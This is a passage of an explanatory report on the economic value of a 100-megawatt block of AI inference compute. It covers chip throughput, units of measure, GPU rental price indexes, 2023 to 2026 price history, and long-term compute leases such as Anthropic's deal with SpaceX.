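# What inference compute for frontier AI models is worth, economically and strategically

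## What a block of inference compute is, and what it means to value one

Inference compute is the computing capacity used to run trained AI models, such as when a chatbot replies to a user or an AI agent writes code. It consists of specialised chips in data centres, and companies trade it in blocks. For example, a cloud company fills a hall with chips, an AI developer rents the hall for several years, and a bank lends against the lease. Valuing a block requires some knowledge of what it contains and what it produces.

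### From electricity to tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference applies the trained weights to new input without changing them. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually bill by the token. Much the same hardware can do both training and inference, though not equally well. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an article by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, many large models run best on the newest racks, while Nvidia's older H100 chip can still be the cheapest way to train.

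*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, works through inference step by step for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to the chips. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store the intermediate results in a cache. Their arithmetic speed limits this stage. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. The chips must read the weights and the cache from memory again for every new token, so decode is limited by memory speed.

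The rack takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read the weights once, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 0.87 seconds of reading, even for a single user. Each pass can serve many users at once, and each extra user adds only about half a millisecond to the time for the whole answer. With 870 users sharing the rack, the batch takes about 1.3 seconds, which is 870 times the output in about 1.5 times the time. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more only slows everyone down. The cost per token is therefore low when the rack is full and very high when it is nearly empty, which is why utilisation, the share of chip time that does useful work, matters so much to a rack's owner.

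These are ideal figures. When Epoch AI calibrated its model against 111 measured runs, estimated output fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

The GB300 is the successor to the GB200, with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 gigabytes of usable memory per chip, and fast links let the 72 chips in a rack work as one machine with about 20 terabytes. Memory limits which models a machine can run. In *AgentX*, a benchmark of chips on coding-agent work, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 does not fit on a single server of B200s, a related chip with less memory. Extra memory can also improve performance per dollar by more than the specifications suggest. On specifications alone, the GB300 should deliver at most 1.25 times the GB200's performance per dollar on the large DeepSeek V4 Pro model. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72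 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a peak of 2.31 times, because the larger memory allowed a more efficient way of spreading the model across the rack.

Each GB300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts of power. SemiAnalysis puts the total at about 2.12 kilowatts when it includes each GB300's share of the host processors, network cards and cooling. Developers look at output per megawatt as well as per dollar because power, which Quilici and colleagues call a critical constraint for data centres, is often harder to get than money.

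### A block of 100 megawatts

The largest leases in this market run for four or five years and cover 50 or 100 megawatts, sometimes more. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300 chips. A 100-megawatt block held for one year is a convenient unit for comparing valuations, because the result of any method can be stated in dollars for that block.

At 2.12 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts supports about 47,200 chips, within 2% of SemiAnalysis's round number. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from the venture investor Wing, puts a 72-chip rack at around 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. That rougher figure would allow about 51,000 chips, before subtracting the power used by equipment outside the racks. A lease may count either the power that reaches the computers or the size of the grid connection, which must also cover cooling and losses in power conversion. Which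 one it counts matters more than the gap between these chip estimates.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 48,000 chips can supply at most about 420 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. If every hour were rented, each dollar of the hourly rate would bring in about $420 million a year in rent. Actual use is lower because chips fail, operators take racks down for repair, and demand falls at night. At 80% utilisation, the block would deliver about 336 million useful GPU-hours.

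### Why no single unit is enough

Providers rent compute by the GPU-hour, which counts an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. Analysts correct for this by converting chips into H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A GB300 performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and the whole block counts as about 121,000 H100s.

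That correction misses most of what makes the newer chip better at inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that also counts memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads the index models. By that measure the block equals about 1.2 million H100s, ten times the earlier figure. Networking alone accounts for a good part of the difference, because the same chip has 1.9 times as much capacity in a 72-chip rack as in a group of eight.

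The index is a model, and it has overestimated throughput at least once. In a test on Kimi K3, GB300s reached about half the throughput that the index implied, according to Darth Sahara's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT. Still, the choice of unit changes the answer to basic questions, such as how fast compute is growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's agent-serving capacity grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

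Megawatts, by contrast, describe the scarce input well but the output badly. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites gains in performance per watt of up to 10, 20 or 25 times for the GB300 over the H100's generation, depending on the model. These are a vendor's best cases, but with even a fraction of those gains, a megawatt of 2026 chips would produce much more than a megawatt of 2023 chips.

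Counting tokens doesn't give a fixed measure of a block of compute, because a rack's token rate depends on how many requests it serves at once. In one benchmark that Nexithon Technologies describes, Nvidia's next-generation rack produced 48,929 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each user received about 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first word. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens a second with almost no wait, but total output fell to 804 tokens a second. Operators choose a point between these extremes to suit their customers.

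The length of the prompt matters as much. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips, could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens a second per user. The total fell fortyfold, from 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Long prompts are now common. In one set of AgentX runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output. In practice the drop is probably smaller, because Epoch AI's calculation assumes the chips process each prompt in full, whereas an agent's session can reuse most of its earlier context from the cache. How much it can reuse depends on storage and software. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, adding a shared storage tier for the cache raised output per GPU-hour 3.7 times on the same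 chips.

| Measure | The 100-megawatt block | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 48,000 GB300s | SemiAnalysis's conversion |
| Chip time | about 420 million GPU-hours a year | every chip, every hour |
| H100-equivalents | about 121,000 | peak 8-bit speed |
| H100s' worth of agent work | about 1.2 million | Epoch AI's modelled index |
| Tokens a second, short prompts | about 280 million | the block's share of Epoch AI's 3.4-million-chip estimate |
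| Tokens a second, long prompts | about 7 million | the same, with 128,000-token prompts |

Rental contracts run in GPU-hours, so GPU-hours are the natural unit for dollars, provided the chip is always named.

### Chips without a model, and a model without chips

Much of the income depends on who owns the model weights, which does not affect anything in the table. The firms with the best models mostly do not own the machines that run them. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A business that pays Anthropic or OpenAI by the token has neither chips nor weights, only permission to send requests on terms that the developer can change.

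An owner of 48,000 chips that has no frontier model (one at or near the best available) can lease the block to a lab that has one, or run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models four months behind the frontier in June. Plenty of chips already run something other than a leading lab's model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the compute those labs don't use goes to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as image generation and recommender systems.

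That owner faces competition from anyone with suitable chips who sells the same open model, which pulls the price of its tokens towards the cost of the hardware. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared 2024 prices for two open models from Meta with the rent of the chips that served them, and the markup appeared to be less than a factor of two. Two models in one year are thin evidence, and a chip shortage could widen the margin. A frontier developer doesn't face this competition over its own model, because nobody else can sell it without the developer's consent. The same racks can therefore earn quite different sums depending on which model they run, and at least part of the extra revenue is due to the weights. A block that comes with the right to run a frontier model is two assets, and an appraiser who credits all the revenue to the chips overvalues them.

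### Cost, price and two kinds of value

Cost is what the owner spends to build the block and keep it running. Price is what someone pays to rent or buy it. Cost and price can differ widely. SemiAnalysis puts a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it and $5.00 an hour for a retail customer who rents it. Value to the holder is how much better off the holder is with the block than without it, which is also the most the holder would pay to keep it. Value to society is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected. It includes what users gain beyond what they pay, subtracts harms such as fraud or pollution, and leaves out profit that one firm merely takes from another.

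A small market shows why price can be far below value. Suppose four GPU-hours are for sale and five buyers want one each. A drug company would pay up to $40, a software firm $15, a bank $8, a film studio $5 and a hobbyist $3. Economists call this ranking by willingness to pay a demand curve. At $4 an hour, the first four buyers pay a total of $16 for something worth $68 to them. The price is close to the studio's $5 because the studio is the last buyer served, and it doesn't reflect the drug company's $40.

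If one hour is removed, the price rises above $5 and the studio drops out. The loss is the studio's $5, whichever machine failed, so the old price of $4 was a decent guide for a small change. If three hours are removed instead, only the drug company is left. The buyers lose uses worth $28, more than twice the $12 that three hours cost at the old price.

By this test the 100-megawatt block is small. Its chips amount to about 1.4% of the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of all AI chips. The market price should roughly measure what buyers as a whole would lose if the block shut down, as long as the remaining hours can move to those who need them most and the price moves freely. Neither condition held well in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip and customers were unwilling to give up what they had, while providers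 changed their posted prices only occasionally. When capacity is sold out at the posted price, some buyers who can't get any would pay more, so the price understates the value of even the last hour.

The same article puts the return on AI tools at five to ten times their cost and calls the debate settled. That overstates the evidence, which comes largely from the experience of SemiAnalysis, a heavy user of such tools that also helps AI labs find chips to rent. The figure is also an average, so it is little guide to the value of the next hour bought. But the claim concerns the upper part of the demand curve, where one would expect value to far exceed price.

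For a single holder, the gap depends mostly on how quickly it could replace the block. A firm that could rent an identical block the next day would lose only the rent and the trouble of moving, however valuable its work, but one that had to wait six months would lose six months of that work.

Each valuation method measures a different part of a block's value. Rental prices show what other customers pay for the same chip-hours today. Long contracts and futures show the prices buyers and sellers will commit to for future chip-hours. Construction cost and useful life show what it would cost to replace the block and, when combined with the present value of its future income, whether it repays the investment. Revenue per chip is the hardware's share of what users pay for the finished tokens. Opportunity cost is the value of the chips' best alternative use, such as training the next model. Strategic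 valuation covers anything a state or firm could do with the block in a crisis, or deny to a rival, that money could not buy at the time. Comparing compute with oil reserves, power plants and ships tests whether it has strategic value in the same way as those older assets.

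## What rental prices measure

Customers regularly rent AI chips, so rental prices are the most direct evidence of what a block of compute is worth. Prices for the same chip vary widely. In November 2026, the provider Beam listed an hour on an H200, an H100 with more memory, at $2.09, while Microsoft Azure listed it at $13.78. Sarı (2026) collected these listings in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* for the research firm AIMultiple. An appraiser has to know what commitment and services a listed rate covers, and whether anybody paid it, before applying it to the 100-megawatt block.

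### Who rents, and for how long

Spot capacity is the loosest arrangement, since the provider can take it back at short notice. It suits jobs that save their progress and can restart elsewhere. For the newest chips, Sarı found spot rates about 46% below the same provider's on-demand rates, before counting the cost of interrupted work. Spot rates can also rise very high in a shortage. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot use of a B200.

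Customers rent on-demand capacity at a posted hourly rate for as long as they like. Much of it is what providers have left after filling their contracts, although some companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in it. It mostly suits customers whose jobs are small, short or hard to predict.

Most rental spending is under privately negotiated contracts. One-year contracts attract companies other than AI labs, along with large buyers who can't get enough capacity elsewhere. SemiAnalysis considers this the most sensitive part of the market because those large buyers' unmet demand reaches it first. Smaller labs and AI start-ups tend to sign for one to three years, typically paying about a quarter of the rent in advance. The biggest labs mostly sign leases of four or five years.

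A shortage in one segment of the rental market spreads to the others. In early 2026, while the big labs waited for huge clusters of new chips, they renewed their old H100 and H200 contracts and also signed shorter ones, so chips that would normally have returned to the one-year market stayed with the labs. Some tenants divided up their clusters and sublet them.

### Why on-demand rates stay flat and then jump

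An on-demand provider usually sets a rate and seldom changes it. Suppose it rents out 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each. Customers take 600 in a slow month and 950 in a good one, and the rate stays at $3 in both. If all 1,000 are rented and the provider expects them to stay rented at a higher rate, it might raise the rate to $3.60. If half sat idle for months, it would lower the rate. A chart of posted rates therefore has long flat stretches with sudden steps between them. SemiAnalysis recommends tracking week-to-week demand through utilisation, which here means the share of chips rented.

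Even utilisation stops tracking demand once every chip is rented, because demand could then double without changing the rental rate or the number of chips in use.

SemiAnalysis finds that posted rental rates often change only after the contract market has shifted. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) puts the spot market about 90 days ahead of contracts but gives no evidence for that figure. The two claims are compatible because SemiAnalysis is describing price lists, while Tunguz uses an index of traded prices.

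### How the indexes are built

A price index has to reduce all this to one number, and the main publishers start from different raw material.

Ornn publishes a compute price index for use in financial contracts. According to Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy*, the index uses completed trades and excludes scraped offers, surveys and estimates. The trades are negotiated deals between data centres and buyers, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*, and Ornn adjusts them for differences in hardware. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, chose this index as the reference for planned futures contracts (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Such an index is limited to the deals its publisher sees, and in a sold-out market there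 may be few new ones.

Silicon Data bases its daily H100 index on prices from rental platforms. When the index launched in May 2025, Silicon Data (2025) cited 3.5 million price points from around the world, which it converts to a standard H100 configuration. This is a far broader base than a set of private deals, but the price listed on a platform is not always what someone paid.

One of SemiAnalysis's two rental price series covers one-year H100 contracts. Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers and reports the 25th to 75th percentile range of their answers. It checks the answers against transaction records and deals it arranges itself. The survey covers private contracts that price lists miss, but many respondents have an interest in where the price goes, as does SemiAnalysis, because it brokers deals.

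The second series, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an hourly weighted average of providers' prices, with at most one price per provider each hour. The largest weights go to hyperscalers, the biggest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller weights go to neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The system rejects a price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and if a provider misses an hour, the system temporarily reuses its last price. SemiAnalysis also blends in its contract survey, but only for the H100, and spreads each new result over time so that the index doesn't jump.

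The most explicit recipe comes from a draft, CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026). It uses posted on-demand rates from neoclouds and marketplaces and leaves hyperscalers out. Each hour the calculation runs as follows:

1. Convert every quote to dollars per chip-hour, remove duplicates, and drop quotes more than 24 hours old.
2. Average each provider's quotes. Exclude a provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted figure, then any provider more than 60% away from the median of those that remain.
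3. Give every remaining quote equal weight, but let no provider carry more than 25% of the total. Spread the excess over the others in proportion to their number of quotes.
4. Publish the weighted average, or repeat the previous figure if fewer than five providers are left.

The cap in the third step can change the index substantially. Suppose there are 100 quotes, 60 from one marketplace at $2.00 and 40 from eight providers at $3.50. With equal weights, the index is 0.60 × $2.00 + 0.40 × $3.50 = $2.60. With the cap, it is 0.25 × $2.00 + 0.75 × $3.50, or about $3.13, which is 20% higher even though the chips and prices are the same.

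The second step can also exclude a provider that has genuinely raised its price, because on-demand rates do jump and a rise from $2.50 to $3.50 looks just like a typing error. The draft readmits an excluded provider once its rate is within 30% of the median, so the exclusion is brief if other providers charge about the same. A provider whose new rate is well above the others could stay excluded until their rates rise too.

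S&P Global, whose Platts division has long priced oil and gas, began publishing GPU compute prices on 1 December 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that S&P assesses 16 prices a day. They cover on-demand and interruptible service on four Nvidia chips, from the H100 to the B300, and are quoted in dollars per GPU-hour or dollars per million output tokens. Cloud companies and traders have yet to adopt them.

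### Asking prices and paid prices

These methods can produce quite different prices. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour. That same week, the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, or 29% more, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they use different data and time windows.

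Discounts off the list price probably explain some of the gap between advertised and transaction prices, but differences in weighting could produce a gap even without discounts. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted about as much as a huge one, while the transaction index gives larger volumes more weight. If one company rents out 900 chips at $2.60 and another rents out 100 at $4.00, the average price per chip is $2.74, but the midpoint of the two list prices is $3.30. Listings are also biased upward, because cheap offers tend to disappear when someone takes them and overpriced ones can stay up for weeks.

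The price customers paid is a better starting point for valuing a block of compute than the advertised rate. The advertised rate is closer to what a new customer with no bargaining power would pay that day, if the chips were available to rent.

### Why hyperscalers charge several times more

Rental prices differ most between types of seller. Google's list price for a server with eight H100s was $88.49 an hour in July 2026, or about $11.06 per chip. Marketplaces and small clouds offered H100s from $1.38 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

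Google's price covers more than the chip. Pulse Intelligence's *Pulse H100 SXM Hyperscaler OD* lists service guarantees, compliance certificates, storage, networking and machine-learning tools as what hyperscalers bundle with it. SemiAnalysis attributes hyperscalers' higher rates to their customers, who are mainly large enterprises that rarely rent from the smaller neoclouds. For example, a bank that already keeps its data with Microsoft, under contracts its lawyers and regulators have accepted, would save little by moving one project to an unfamiliar provider, even at a quarter of the hourly rate. Hyperscalers also offer lower rates to customers who commit in advance, so the list price overstates what many customers pay.

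Pulse Intelligence keeps hyperscaler prices in a separate index for this reason. SemiAnalysis includes them in its composite, which was still only about $2.80 for an H100 in March 2026. An average that gave much weight to rates like Google's $11.06 could not have been that low. SemiAnalysis prefers inputs that move with the market to static price lists, so the hyperscaler prices it uses are presumably spot rates or something similar.

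The owner of a bare 100-megawatt block of chips can't charge the $11 an hour that Google charges for an H100. Most of Google's premium pays for its cloud business and customer relationships, which don't come with the chips.

### Prices from 2023 to late 2026

The H100 has the longest record. SemiAnalysis' history includes these figures, in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
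|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

Chips were scarce in 2023, but supply caught up, and providers competed to keep their machines busy before the next generation arrived. The middle of the one-year range fell to its low of $1.70 in October 2025. Most people in the market expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) took over, because Blackwell chips do the same work much more cheaply.

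Instead, demand for the old chips held up. SemiAnalysis attributes this at first to the spread of open-weight models, then to image and video generation, and above all to AI agents that run many steps at once. Supply also tightened. By early 2026, contract prices for some kinds of memory were four to five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by even more than the extra memory cost them, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters as a result. One-year H100 contracts passed $2 in late January and reached $2.35 in March, almost 40% above the low. Some customers renewed two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate.

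The composite index fell slightly, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, during the sharpest rise in contract prices in the series. A lender watching only the composite would have seen almost no change.

Blackwell prices rose faster. Tunguz reports that on Ornn's index the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, and that its premium over the H200 widened to $1.80, after shrinking to $0.28 the previous November. Tunguz connects the jumps to launches of new frontier models that need more memory. That may be partly right, but labs release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a launch. Other April figures were lower. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports that B200 deals cleared at about $3.82 and B300 deals at about $4.03, and SemiAnalysis' composite had the B200 at $3.68. Some of the difference is timing, because a monthly figure lags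 a late-April reading when prices are climbing this fast.

Rental prices kept rising through the summer and autumn. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for compute, gave median on-demand rates for August of $3.38 for the H100, $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300. Sarı's medians for early November were $3.92, $7.99 and $9.32. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports, using Silicon Data's figures, that spot rents for the B200 rose 28% between May and November. Prices for 12-month contracts rose 22% and those for 24-month contracts 14%, so buyers were bidding up immediate use more than later use. Rents for the B200 also rose considerably more than those for the H100 and A100.

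Around 21 November, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the H100 at $3.10, the B200 at $6.94 and the B300 at $7.59. The B300 figure is nearly double what Compute Desk reported for April.

By the end of that month there were signs that the market was turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B300's implied rental price fell 5.7% in the week to 28 November, although the B200's rose 4.7%.

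### What the block would rent for

The public indexes cover the B300, the version of this chip used in ordinary eight-chip servers. The block's GB300s should be worth more per hour to a customer running large models, because fast links connect the 72 chips in each rack. A customer running smaller models gains little from the rack. The B300 rate is therefore a usable estimate for the block's chips and, if anything, a low one.

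At Silicon Data's $7.59, a fully rented year brings in 420 million × $7.59, or about $3.2 billion. Other rates give quite different answers:

| Basis | Dollars per GPU-hour | The block, per year |
|---|---|---|
| B300, reserved, posted median (Sarı) | 5.02 | $2.1 billion |
| B300, index (Silicon Data) | 7.59 | $3.2 billion |
| B300, on-demand, posted median (Sarı) | 9.32 | $3.9 billion |
| B300, implied price (EconoTimes) | 10.85 | $4.6 billion |

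All four figures date from November 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. They also assume that every chip is rented out every hour. At 80% utilisation, the $3.2 billion becomes about $2.6 billion. Utilisation matters less under a contract, where the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. On Sarı's figures, renting on demand at $9.32 earns an owner more than a contract at $5.02 only if customers rent the chips for more than 54% of the hours. The comparison is rough, because the two medians come from different sets of providers and the reserved median mixes contracts of different lengths.

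Company disclosures provide a check that doesn't depend on price lists. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared yearly revenue per megawatt across actual deals. Of two neoclouds, CoreWeave gets about $40 million per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, and IREN gets over $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Five-year deals pay even less. At these rates, the 100-megawatt block would earn about $4 billion a year on short contracts and over $2 billion on three-year ones. Each megawatt of the block supplies about 4.2 million GPU-hours a year, so the rates equal roughly $9.50 and $4.80 per GPU-hour. These are close to Sarı's on-demand and reserved medians, although the deals may involve different chips and ways of counting megawatts.

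Much of the spread in the table therefore comes from how long customers commit, since owners accept a lower rate in return for a guaranteed one. A one-year contract should fall between CoreWeave's short deals and IREN's three-year ones, and $3.2 billion is about the middle of that range.

### Whether 48,000 chips would fetch that price

Most of the indexes price one chip at a time, and many of the deals and listings behind them are small. Putting 48,000 chips on the market at once could push the price down. How far depends on the size of the market they enter and on how much more customers rent when the price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If a 1% price cut raises the quantity rented by *e*%, and the block adds a share *s* to supply, then

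new price = old price × (1 + *s*)^(−1/*e*)

SemiAnalysis describes demand as relatively inelastic for now, so suppose *e* is 0.5. The block is about 1.4% of the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Adding it to a single market of that size would have lowered the price by less than 3%, and the block would still have earned about $3.1 billion.

But most of those chips are tied up in long leases. If only one in twenty is available for short-term rent, or about 170,000 chips, the block adds 28% to supply, the price falls from $7.59 to about $4.60, and the year's rent is $1.9 billion. With an elasticity of 1, the rent is $2.5 billion. The one-in-twenty share is an assumption, and the real share could be well above or below it. But an owner who rushed to rent out the whole block short-term could lose a third of the index value or more. A company that already rents out other chips short-term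 would lose more, because the price of those chips would fall too.

Sellers avoid much of this by renting directly to a large buyer. A lab that needs tens of thousands of connected chips can't assemble them from small listings, so it may pay more per hour for a single block, and CoreWeave's short contracts suggest that some do. The seller then risks depending on one or two customers. SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic and Google on deals that either customer could end with 90 days' notice after an initial period. HSBC estimated that the two customers paid between $22 million and $50 million per megawatt a year. In late November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic returned chips and SpaceX's rent for Blackwell chips fell from $15.50 to about $11, evidently per GPU-hour. On a block of 48,000 chips, that cut costs the seller $1.9 billion a year.

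That fall can't all be attributed to the returned chips, because other capacity was coming up for rent at the same time. Parekh expects US restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free up more. The new rate was still well above Silicon Data's $7.59. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast the rent on a large, short-notice deal can change, but weak evidence of how one block of chips affects the market.

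A company trying to rent 48,000 chips has the opposite problem. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none available. In November Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings, though many of the rest didn't give their stock status. A firm that lost the block and had to replace it immediately would probably pay well over the index price, if it could find the chips at all. An owner who had to rent the block out immediately would probably get less than the index price.

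## What long contracts and futures say about future value

A rental index gives the current price of an hour of chip time, but the owner of the 100-megawatt block will be selling hours for years. In May 2026 one contract appeared to put a price on those later hours. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to a filing SpaceX made for its stock-market listing. Bloomberg Law reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The capacity is in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area.

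### The Colossus lease

Colossus 1 has about 220,000 chips, which can supply about 1.93 billion GPU-hours a year. The annual rent of $15 billion therefore works out to $7.78 per GPU-hour. In April 2026, one-year H100 contracts cost at most $2.70 an hour, and deals for the much newer B300 were priced at about $4.03. A rate of $7.78 would have been extraordinarily high for a site that opened in 2024 with H100s.

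The figure is too high because the rent also pays for an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. The true average depends on how many chips that part contains:

| Chips rented in Colossus 2 | Chips in total | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 220,000 | 7.78 |
| 55,000 | 275,000 | 6.23 |
| 110,000 | 330,000 | 5.19 |
| 220,000 | 440,000 | 3.89 |

Even the correct average would combine old chips with new ones. If the chips in Colossus 1 rented at $2.70 an hour, the top of the April range for H100s, they would account for $5.2 billion a year, leaving $9.8 billion for Colossus 2. That would pay for about 278,000 chips at April's B300 price, or about 72,000 at the $15.50 an hour that Parekh reports for SpaceX's Blackwell chips before late November. The lease could therefore reflect an ordinary price for many new chips or a very high price for far fewer. HSBC's range of $22 million to $50 million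 per megawatt for SpaceX's two big customers leaves a similar gap, since $15 billion would pay for 680 megawatts at the low end of the range and 300 at the high end.

The $45 billion total is no more certain than the hourly rate. The 35 months at the full fee, from July 2026 to May 2029, come to $43.75 billion, and reduced fees for May and June 2026 make up the rest. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Once any initial period has passed, Anthropic is committed at any given time to only about three more months of fees, which is $3.75 billion, or about 8% of the total.

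The rent SpaceX can expect to collect depends on how likely the two companies are to stay. If there were a 2% chance each month that one of them gave notice, the expected rent from July 2026 onward would be about $33 billion. At 5% a month, it would be about $23 billion. Both probabilities are invented, but they show how much a modest monthly chance of exit reduces the value of a three-year contract.

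Because of the exit clause, the monthly fee is also weak evidence of what rents will be in 2029. Anthropic can leave or ask for a lower rate if the market falls well below the lease rate, and SpaceX can take the chips back if the market rises well above it. The fee is closer to a three-month price that both companies expect to keep renewing. Anthropic returned chips in late November, only about six months into the lease.

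### Commitments in the hundreds of billions

The Colossus lease is small compared with Anthropic's other spending commitments. Totals reported in the press for the fixed commitments in its October 2026 prospectus range from about $441 billion to $800 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that all future spending commitments came to about $895 billion in a November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

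The same contracts can produce totals this far apart because there are several ways to count commitments. The Colossus lease would add nearly $45 billion to a total that counts every contract at its full length, but only $3.75 billion to one that counts just the payments Anthropic can't avoid. Totals might also differ in whether they include unfinished data centres and spending on things other than compute. The largest figure is therefore a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay whatever happens.

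The value also depends on when the payments are made. If Anthropic paid $895 billion in equal yearly amounts over ten years, the present value (what those payments are worth today, after discounting for time and risk) would be about $600 billion at a discount rate of 8%.

An appraiser can't convert any of these totals into a price per GPU-hour without knowing the number and type of chips covered, and for which years. The totals are better evidence of how much a leading lab will risk to secure capacity. A lab that expected to rent the same machines for half the price in 2029 would have little reason to commit now, unless it feared that none would be available. Large commitments can therefore reflect fear of a shortage as much as a belief that rents will stay high.

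The value of such a promise to a data centre's owner also depends on whether the tenant can keep it. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the company can meet the commitments in full only if it keeps growing quickly. A lender would therefore discount a ten-year lease to an AI lab more heavily than the same lease to a government.

### Future rents implied by contract length

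Comparing contracts of different lengths gives a more direct view of future rents. If a one-year contract costs $6 an hour and a two-year contract costs $5, the second year must be worth about $4, because $6 and $4 average to $5. Bond and electricity traders use the same arithmetic to find what buyers and sellers expect for a later period.

The deals that Cape Fear Advisors compared allow a rough version for compute. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months work out at about $9.50 per GPU-hour, and IREN's three-year contracts at about $4.80. Taking the short contracts as a price for the first six months, and ignoring discounting, the implied rent for the remaining two and a half years is

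(3 × $4.80 − 0.5 × $9.50) / 2.5 = $3.86

That is about 60% below the short-term rate. At the three-year rate, the 100-megawatt block would earn about $6.0 billion over the term. If November's index price of $7.59 lasted for three years, the block would earn $9.6 billion.

The $3.86 is probably lower than the rent owners expect, because the calculation treats the whole discount for a guaranteed rate as a forecast of falling rents. The two companies' deals may also involve different chips. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a 60% drop.

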